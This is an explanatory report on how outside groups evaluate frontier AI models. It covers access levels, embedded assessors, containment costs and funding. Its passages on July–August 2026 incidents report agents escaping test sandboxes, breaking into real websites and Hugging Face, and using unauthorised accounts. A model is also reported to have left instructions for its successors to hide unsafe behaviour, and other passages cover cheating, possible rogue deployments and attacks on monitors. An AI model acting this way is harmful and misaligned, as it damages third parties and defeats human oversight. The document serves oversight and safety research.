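Researchers took up the proposal again at an online workshop on 28 October 2024, with organisers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, reports that many speakers supported safe harbours and shared standards for testing. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former security tester, explained that even a researcher with permission may not know whom to tell about a flaw. A flaw in a model's API, for example, affects the developer and every company that has built a product on that API.

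Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, an adaptation of the system that software companies use for security bugs. Under his framework, developers would publish more about what a model is for, automated checks would help verify reports, and an adjudication process would handle disputes. The list of reportable problems would grow as people found new uses for a model. This would be useful for AI because a biased answer or bad medical advice may be a serious flaw even when the software is working as designed.

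### Telling testers from attackers

Providers have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. Someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon sends much the same requests as someone trying to make one. The provider's software obstructs the research if it blocks these requests, but allowing them also helps attackers.

Longpre and colleagues reply that their protections would apply only to people who obey the law and the reporting rules. This is a convincing defence of the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine what someone did with a dangerous answer, and an attacker who broke the rules would lose the protection. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because an appeal against a suspended account comes after the model has answered. That hardly matters for most tests, since an output such as an offensive joke does limited damage. But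 when a test might produce instructions for a biological weapon, the provider needs to know who is asking before the model replies.

Vetting in advance by an independent organisation is therefore better for the most dangerous tests. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study data from Meta's social networks. But a university that is responsible for any misuse of its keys will probably be cautious, and may turn away people it doesn't employ. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could also pick only a few partners or exclude their critics. Lama Ahmad, who worked on red teaming at OpenAI, told the 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust in which fields.

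A sensible scheme would vet evaluators according to how dangerous their research is, requiring approval to remove a model's safeguards but not to test for political bias. Most small groups could then work without an application, but providers would still have a lot of control over the research that matters most for catastrophic risks.

### Restricted models in 2026

That control became more important in 2026, when the strongest models weren't always on general sale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations in June, then paused access to its latest models the same month. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders thought the American government's intervention could weaken the country's defences. So even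 a group Anthropic had approved could lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

An outsider can still buy access to most of a provider's models, but with safeguards that change what a test measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's generally available models come with classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking activity. If a model with these safeguards solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks and the classifiers block another 50, the model could be capable of solving anywhere from 20 to 70 without them. The score of 20 is useful to a buyer judging the product, but an evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with the model's weights needs a version without the classifiers. Anthropic gives such versions to chosen security evaluators and some early partners.

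### Vetted testers and agents that left the test

In July 2026, problems at these chosen evaluators interrupted testing. On 23 July Anthropic began checking records of its evaluations and found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. A week later it disclosed that three of its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards in an environment that a third party had accidentally left connected to the internet. The earliest incident was in April.

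On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents involving outside testers. Irregular, a security company, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

The other incident happened at AISI, which had disabled the classifiers and given agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI's security monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an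 hour.

These incidents show the limits of vetting, which can identify people who would misuse a model. Both organisations had permission and experience, and neither intended harm, but the agents still did damage. Providers now have reason to check how well an evaluator can contain an agent, as well as who the evaluator is.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed them by 31 August. Its own cyber evaluations stopped only briefly. A pause of several weeks could use up all the time outside evaluators get with a model before its release.

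In August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and handles incidents. It did not announce new rules. The company said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation while making the tests safer. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's advice on designing such tests, had come out only in May.

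### What containment asks of a small team

Anthropic's requirements are more specific. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running the agent, by default, in a hardened sandbox. This is an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The team must check this isolation before each evaluation and keep the API keys outside the sandbox.

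Before the real test, the team should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, while people supervise it closely. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a rare escape could easily not happen in the first few. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping on each run, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trial runs would include no escapes, but an 86% chance that an evaluation of 2,000 runs would include at least one.

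The team must also confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent that can't complete a task may look for a way around it outside the test. Until recently, a broken task, like those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, mainly distorted a score, but with a capable agent and an imperfect sandbox, it could also lead to an attack on someone else's computer.

Each prompt must state what the agent may and may not do during the test. Anthropic wants the team to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an agent told that it has no access may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation. An automatic monitor must track the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must end any run that breaks the rules and alert a person.

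Suppose a small team wants to run 50 hacking tasks ten times each. At the $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its shorter security tasks, the model would cost $5,000. If each run lasts five hours and the team runs 20 at once, the evaluation takes 125 hours. Using the earlier rate of $100 an hour for a specialist, containment might cost:

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build the sandbox and monitor | 10 person-days | $8,000 |
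| Supervise attempts to escape | 5 person-days | $4,000 |
| Confirm that the 50 tasks have solutions | 2 hours each | $10,000 |
| Keep someone available during the runs | 125 hours | $12,500 |
| **Total** | | **$34,500** |

The assumptions are rough, and a team could reuse the sandbox and monitor in later studies, but containment would cost about seven times as much as running the model. The 125 hours would also take more than five days without a break, so one researcher couldn't cover them alone. The team would have to stop the agents overnight or find other people to respond to alarms.

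Safer tests may also be less realistic. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't download tools as an attacker would, so it may look less capable than it is. Anthropic allows internet access in some cases, but first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably stop an agent that goes too far. A group with little security experience may find that hard to demonstrate.

These practices don't apply to customers who use Anthropic's safeguarded models. A small team can also download an open-weight model and test it without asking a provider, although the model's licence may set conditions. The team would avoid the risk of a suspended account, but it would need a secure sandbox just as much, because an agent running on a university's own hardware can also break into someone else's website.

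## Researcher access programmes, from API credits to embedded assessors

Developers can supply some of what outside evaluators lack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have run programmes that let researchers apply for API credits, which pay for model use. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went much further by letting a few evaluation groups work inside their companies.

### What credits buy

Suppose a university group receives $1,000 in credits. At the costs given earlier, it could run any one of the following:

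| Evaluation | Cost of one full run | What $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| The hundred chemistry questions | $4 | 250 runs |
| One agent on GAIA, median | $140 | 7 runs |
| One agent on the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard, median | $800 | 1 run |
| PaperBench with OpenAI's o1 | $9,500 | 2 of the 20 papers |
| FrontierMath Erdős | $20,400 | 3 of the 68 conjectures |

A grant of this size is generous for question-and-answer tests, but it pays for only one pass by one agent through the leaderboard. Eight passes, which would show how reliable the agent is, would cost $6,400. Credits also work only with the company that issued them, so a group comparing models from three developers needs three grants or some cash. Credits don't cover an engineer's pay either, and setting up one agent benchmark could cost $20,000 in engineering time, by the estimate above.

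API credits by themselves change only what a researcher pays for access. The researcher still tests a released model with its safeguards on and sees only the text it produces.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary for describing deeper access. It defines three access levels based on what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. Each level includes everything in the level below.

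| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, saved versions from during training (checkpoints), raw reasoning, a version without safety training, a switch for the safety classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies |
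| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards, statements about internal test results | Internal test methods, settings used when the model runs | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, scaffold design |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access to a model can make a test more precise, for example by letting evaluators read log-probabilities. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write, and the log-probability is the logarithm of that number. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 70%. An evaluator who can read the log-probability gets that figure from a single query, while one who sees only the chosen answers would need about 320 samples to estimate it to within five percentage points.

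In the earlier formula for the variance of an average score, this removes the part that comes from the model's inconsistency and leaves only the part that comes from chance in the designer's choice of questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the added precision could partly compensate for a short testing period. The approach is much less useful for agents, whose success depends on thousands of tokens and on what their tools return.

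AL3 gives evaluators access to the model's internals, including its activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and gradients show how small changes to its weights would change its output. Evaluators can use both to look for abilities that the model hides or its safety training suppresses. Developers have reason to worry about this access, since researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions and that gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" already.

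The levels don't fully match their names. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as minimal information, but it includes performance figures for safeguards, which they elsewhere class as substantial information. They also count some access to activations as grey-box, the middle category of model access, but AL2 doesn't include it.

Many evaluators had not received even AL1 access. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, a quarter of the 20 business days included in AL1. Relying only on public information, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given anyone more than 20 days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. METR (2026) had roughly AL1's model access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. A credit programme that covers only released models doesn't provide AL1 access.

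### OpenAI's usual terms for testers

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work for approval before publishing it. OpenAI offers all testers payment or API credits that do not depend on the results, though some decline the compensation.

One extract treats anything a tester learns from an unreleased model as confidential, including the tester's own results. The model's status is judged on the date of the proposed publication, so this restriction would normally lapse when the model is released. But OpenAI may never release the version without safety training, and that version often matters most for measuring dangerous abilities. Another extract ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows non-commercial research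 on publicly available versions without OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI also sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests rather than run their own. Before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few groups outside the large developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI shared its rollouts and methods with reviewers over several weeks. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had accepted and why it had rejected others.

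A university group with the right specialists and no GPUs can realistically review a developer's evaluations. A reviewer can catch a bad method or an overconfident conclusion, but depends on the developer for the evidence and may not notice a missing result.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

By 2026 several evaluators thought that even good access to a finished model wasn't enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, so it could cause harm before evaluators test it. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Finally, a model may detect a test and behave differently.

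A late test can miss earlier problems. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the final model might have seen honest answers and had no reason to suspect this, but the training records contain much better evidence of it.

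In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

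In September Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under that accord, OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

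Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether any have occurred while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect them.

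OpenAI will provide relevant code and data for this work, training run results including the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

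Apollo will publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because the finding is bad for OpenAI. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

The rules on conversations are stricter. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

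This is better than the arrangement for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn that something is missing. But the ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable depends on OpenAI's motive, which Apollo can't observe. The most damaging finding may also rely on the most confidential detail.

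METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, read rollouts from training and evaluation, see the monitors' records, and set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of its monitors, but the two organisations had not settled the scope when the announcement came out.

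OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had wanted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes investigating a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A search of one training run covers part of the investigation into incidents. The monitor assessment would help with the question of undetected harm, but neither assignment appears to address how much AI is speeding up research.

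Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training. OpenAI will give it access to the tests, their results, researchers who can explain them, and selected models, including some unreleased ones. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

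Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs, look for the causes of faults and help to improve alignment. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help could well make the models safer, but the agreement's main purpose isn't to inform the public about whether they are safe.

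The agreements match Charnock's levels unevenly. Apollo and METR can query checkpoints, which is AL1 model access, but they also get kinds of training and monitoring records that the taxonomy places at AL3 or leaves out. Goodfire will analyse the model's internals, so it seems to have AL3 access to the model. This may be the kind of white-box work on a closed model that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks both exceed the 20 business days.

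### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many researchers said the November terms fell well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

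Even Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired joined the criticism. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. The three have their own dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

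Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will learn a lot about models and monitors, but they have no general brief to ask, for example, whether managers overruled a safety team before a launch.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

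Some of the restrictions are easy to defend. Slack contains personal messages and commercial plans as well as safety discussions, and an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier.

### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

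METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the information. These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

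METR is the only group with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require removals that the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

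Anthropic's tiers include publication rights, which Charnock's levels leave out. An evaluator with AL3 access could have every gradient and training record and still be unable to tell anyone what it found. The levels also don't cover private conversations with staff. These two issues caused much of the argument in 2026, so a standard for embedded evaluation would need to address them as well as access to the model.

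Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell had no inside knowledge of the project, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with a single incident. METR will have to choose what to examine, and a clean report on one part of the company will be weak evidence about the rest.

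### What a university could use

Embedding also takes a lot of skilled labour. Apollo's six people will work about 440 days between them over four months, assuming a 220-day working year. At the $100 an hour assumed throughout for specialists, their labour alone would cost $352,000, excluding computing. Few university labs could send six experienced people to a company for that long, and a doctoral student would take a risk by basing a thesis on evidence that the company might remove.

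Other researchers can't repeat an embedded assessor's work, so readers have to trust the assessor's account of documents they will never see. Anyone with enough money can rerun a credit-funded test of a public model for as long as the provider offers the model, and can find mistakes, as Liu did on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. But the assessor's account may be the best evidence available for questions about training runs and internal incidents, because researchers can't answer them with API credits.

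Most university groups would gain more from something between API credits and embedding, such as AL2 access through an API. A team of two or three could then fine-tune a closed model, read its log-probabilities or test it without classifiers, without working in the developer's offices. Developers have already offered parts of this. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with details of known weaknesses, and that OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune some models on their own data. Developers would have to vet many more people to offer all of this more widely. Under the current programmes, they also choose whom to admit.

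## Public institutes, public computing and grants

Together, governments and charitable foundations can supply money, engineers and hardware for evaluation that developers have no interest in funding. But even a government institute may depend on the developer for permission to test a closed model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably comes closer to lab-scale resources than any other evaluator outside the AI companies. It has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that budget is about $86 million a year, roughly 2,000 times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on computing.

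In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked the government for the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

AISI tests leading models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. In April 2026 it found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own tests. AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked.

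Any outside tester can run into this problem, because when a test exposes a flaw, the developer changes the safeguards and the result no longer describes the product. The evaluator then needs a second round of access just as the company is preparing to launch. OpenAI's fix may well have worked, and the company also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. But AISI could not delay the release until it had checked the fix, and OpenAI was not obliged to follow AISI's advice.

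The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release with developers' permission. Its technical role requires more stable leadership than it has had. Transformer relayed a report that the department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then reversed the decision as he was starting the job. The post reportedly went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

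Other public bodies have less access than either institute. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left behind when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and AISI. Even within the American government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had no access.

### What public computing pays for

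The UK government has opened a supercomputer called Isambard-AI in Bristol and committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource offers shared computing to researchers who apply for it.

A university can use these machines to run open-weight models, but not closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Someone testing a closed model could still use public hardware for the task environments and for any models that the agent trains, but would have to buy the tokens separately. How much an allocation of GPU time saves therefore depends on the test:

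| Test | Total computing cost | Part that free GPU time would cover |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, one open-weight model | 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours | All of it |
| MLE-bench with OpenAI's o1-preview, one pass | $5,500 | $2,700 |
| PaperBench with OpenAI's o1 | $9,500 | A few hundred dollars |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one closed model | Up to $20,400 | None |

Public computing is most useful for studying a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers inspect and alter their activations remotely. A group without GPUs can therefore run white-box experiments that no developer lets the public run on a closed model. The results may not apply to closed models, which can differ in size, training and safeguards.

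Evaluators also have to compete for time on public machines. The UK government plans to guarantee dedicated computing for AISI and for its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 7,600 GPUs running for a year.

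The average start-up asked for roughly 335,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 80 runs of HELM even if each run used the most compute in HELM's range. Most evaluations would use very little of a national supercomputer's capacity, so a small share reserved for evaluators could support many groups. Applications would need quick decisions, because a model may be out of date by the time a committee approves a project to test it.

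### Grants for outside evaluators

Cash is more flexible than GPU time because a researcher can spend it on tokens, engineers or human experts, if the funder accepts the budget. AISI has more than £15 million for grants. One of its programmes, the Challenge Fund, had £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would pay for 25 projects at the maximum size.

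A grant of £200,000, about $260,000 at the same exchange rate, can support serious work on one question but not a permanent staff. It would just cover the human working time behind METR's original time-horizon study, estimated at $253,000, leaving almost nothing for building the tasks or running the models. Alternatively, it could pay for setting up one agent benchmark, maintaining it for a year and doing nine full runs of FrontierMath Erdős.

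AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international programme that funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in a statement quoted by the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg that the project would provide computing as well as money. Both would help evaluators of open-weight models, who need GPUs and someone to operate them.

AI developers and philanthropists jointly finance the AI Safety Fund, which has had over $10 million since late 2023. More than 100 applicants competed in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The winners included a University of Illinois project to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers, so universities can get grants for agent evaluation as well as question-and-answer tests.

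Some philanthropic grants pay specifically for computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 from Coefficient Giving for a "compute budget". Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on one model's attempts at FrontierMath Erdős, so $600,000 would cover fewer than three such studies. Coefficient Giving also supports the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving helped pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the audit of τ-bench. Much of the field would struggle if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

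### METR's $71 million

METR's funding has grown well beyond the scale of a project grant. In August 2026 it announced on its *Updates* page about $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to a tax filing reported by CNBC (2026).

Comparing these two figures exaggerates METR's growth if donors pay the $71 million commitment over several years. Over three years, it would come to about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 figure. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had already announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, which is more than METR's total contributions for that year.

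Even so, METR can now afford almost any of the evaluations described above. The 20 new 40-hour tasks that would extend its time-horizon chart might cost $680,000 in human working time, or about 1% of the new commitments. Hiring is harder. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

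METR also has access that it could not get with money alone. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the main finding was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone knowing.

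METR therefore no longer counts as an example of evaluation without lab-scale resources. It is tiny compared with a developer, but it has enough money for inference and human experts, and more access to unreleased models than almost any other outsider. It is still short of staff, and developers can withdraw its access.

Some of METR's work that required access to developers' systems has been cheap. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost about $24,000. Earlier in the year, a single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic, also in three weeks. Many university security groups could afford a project of that size if a developer gave them access.

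An evaluator that holds company secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a university lab would need good security before a developer could reasonably trust it with such secrets.

Access also doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR described the important redactions as far as it could, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the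 conclusions.

### When developers pay

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free tokens, according to its description of its partnerships. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its fundraising page. The free tokens are probably a smaller conflict of interest than the access. METR could easily pay the $20,000 or so that an evaluation might cost, but losing access to unreleased models would hurt it much more.

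Other evaluators need fees to survive. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares their position with that of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators may own shares in a developer from an earlier job, or hope to work for one later. They report that research on financial auditing shows such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

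Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet a month earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluations. It justified this by the urgency of the work and the lack of any settled funding system, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so this is less worrying than the same contract with a ten-person start-up, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator and pays it directly.

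Evaluators funded by philanthropy may still have an indirect conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published conditions for embedded evaluation. He argues that billionaires with investments in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of these evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust evaluators of oil companies who had similar connections.

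His argument concerns structure and public trust, and he doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. METR has published results that presumably wouldn't benefit its donors' portfolios, including the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. But he applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning about the connections. Some readers will, even if METR reports every result honestly.

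*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much research on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator who already believes AI could destroy humanity might be too quick to see danger, just as one with financial ties to developers might be too lenient. Government funding avoids the link to investors, but public institutes still hire from the same small pool of experts. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

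Publishing methods and data offers some protection against both biases, but evaluators who work inside a company often can't do so.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, so no single company could reward a favourable report or punish a critical one. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, which would make each company's contribution about $10 million to $50 million. The smaller contribution would pay for the labour of 27 teams like the one Apollo Research sent to OpenAI.

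An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, approve their methods, and rotate those who had worked with one company too long. It would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They think independent management would also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.

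The proposal has several weaknesses:

- Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying. A compulsory levy would fix this but requires a law.
- Capital spending is an uneven measure of size. A developer that rents its data centres could pay much less than one that builds them, unless the formula also counted rent.
- Evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole, and perhaps on one committee. If it approved only familiar methods, a critic with an unusual approach might find nobody else to pay for it.
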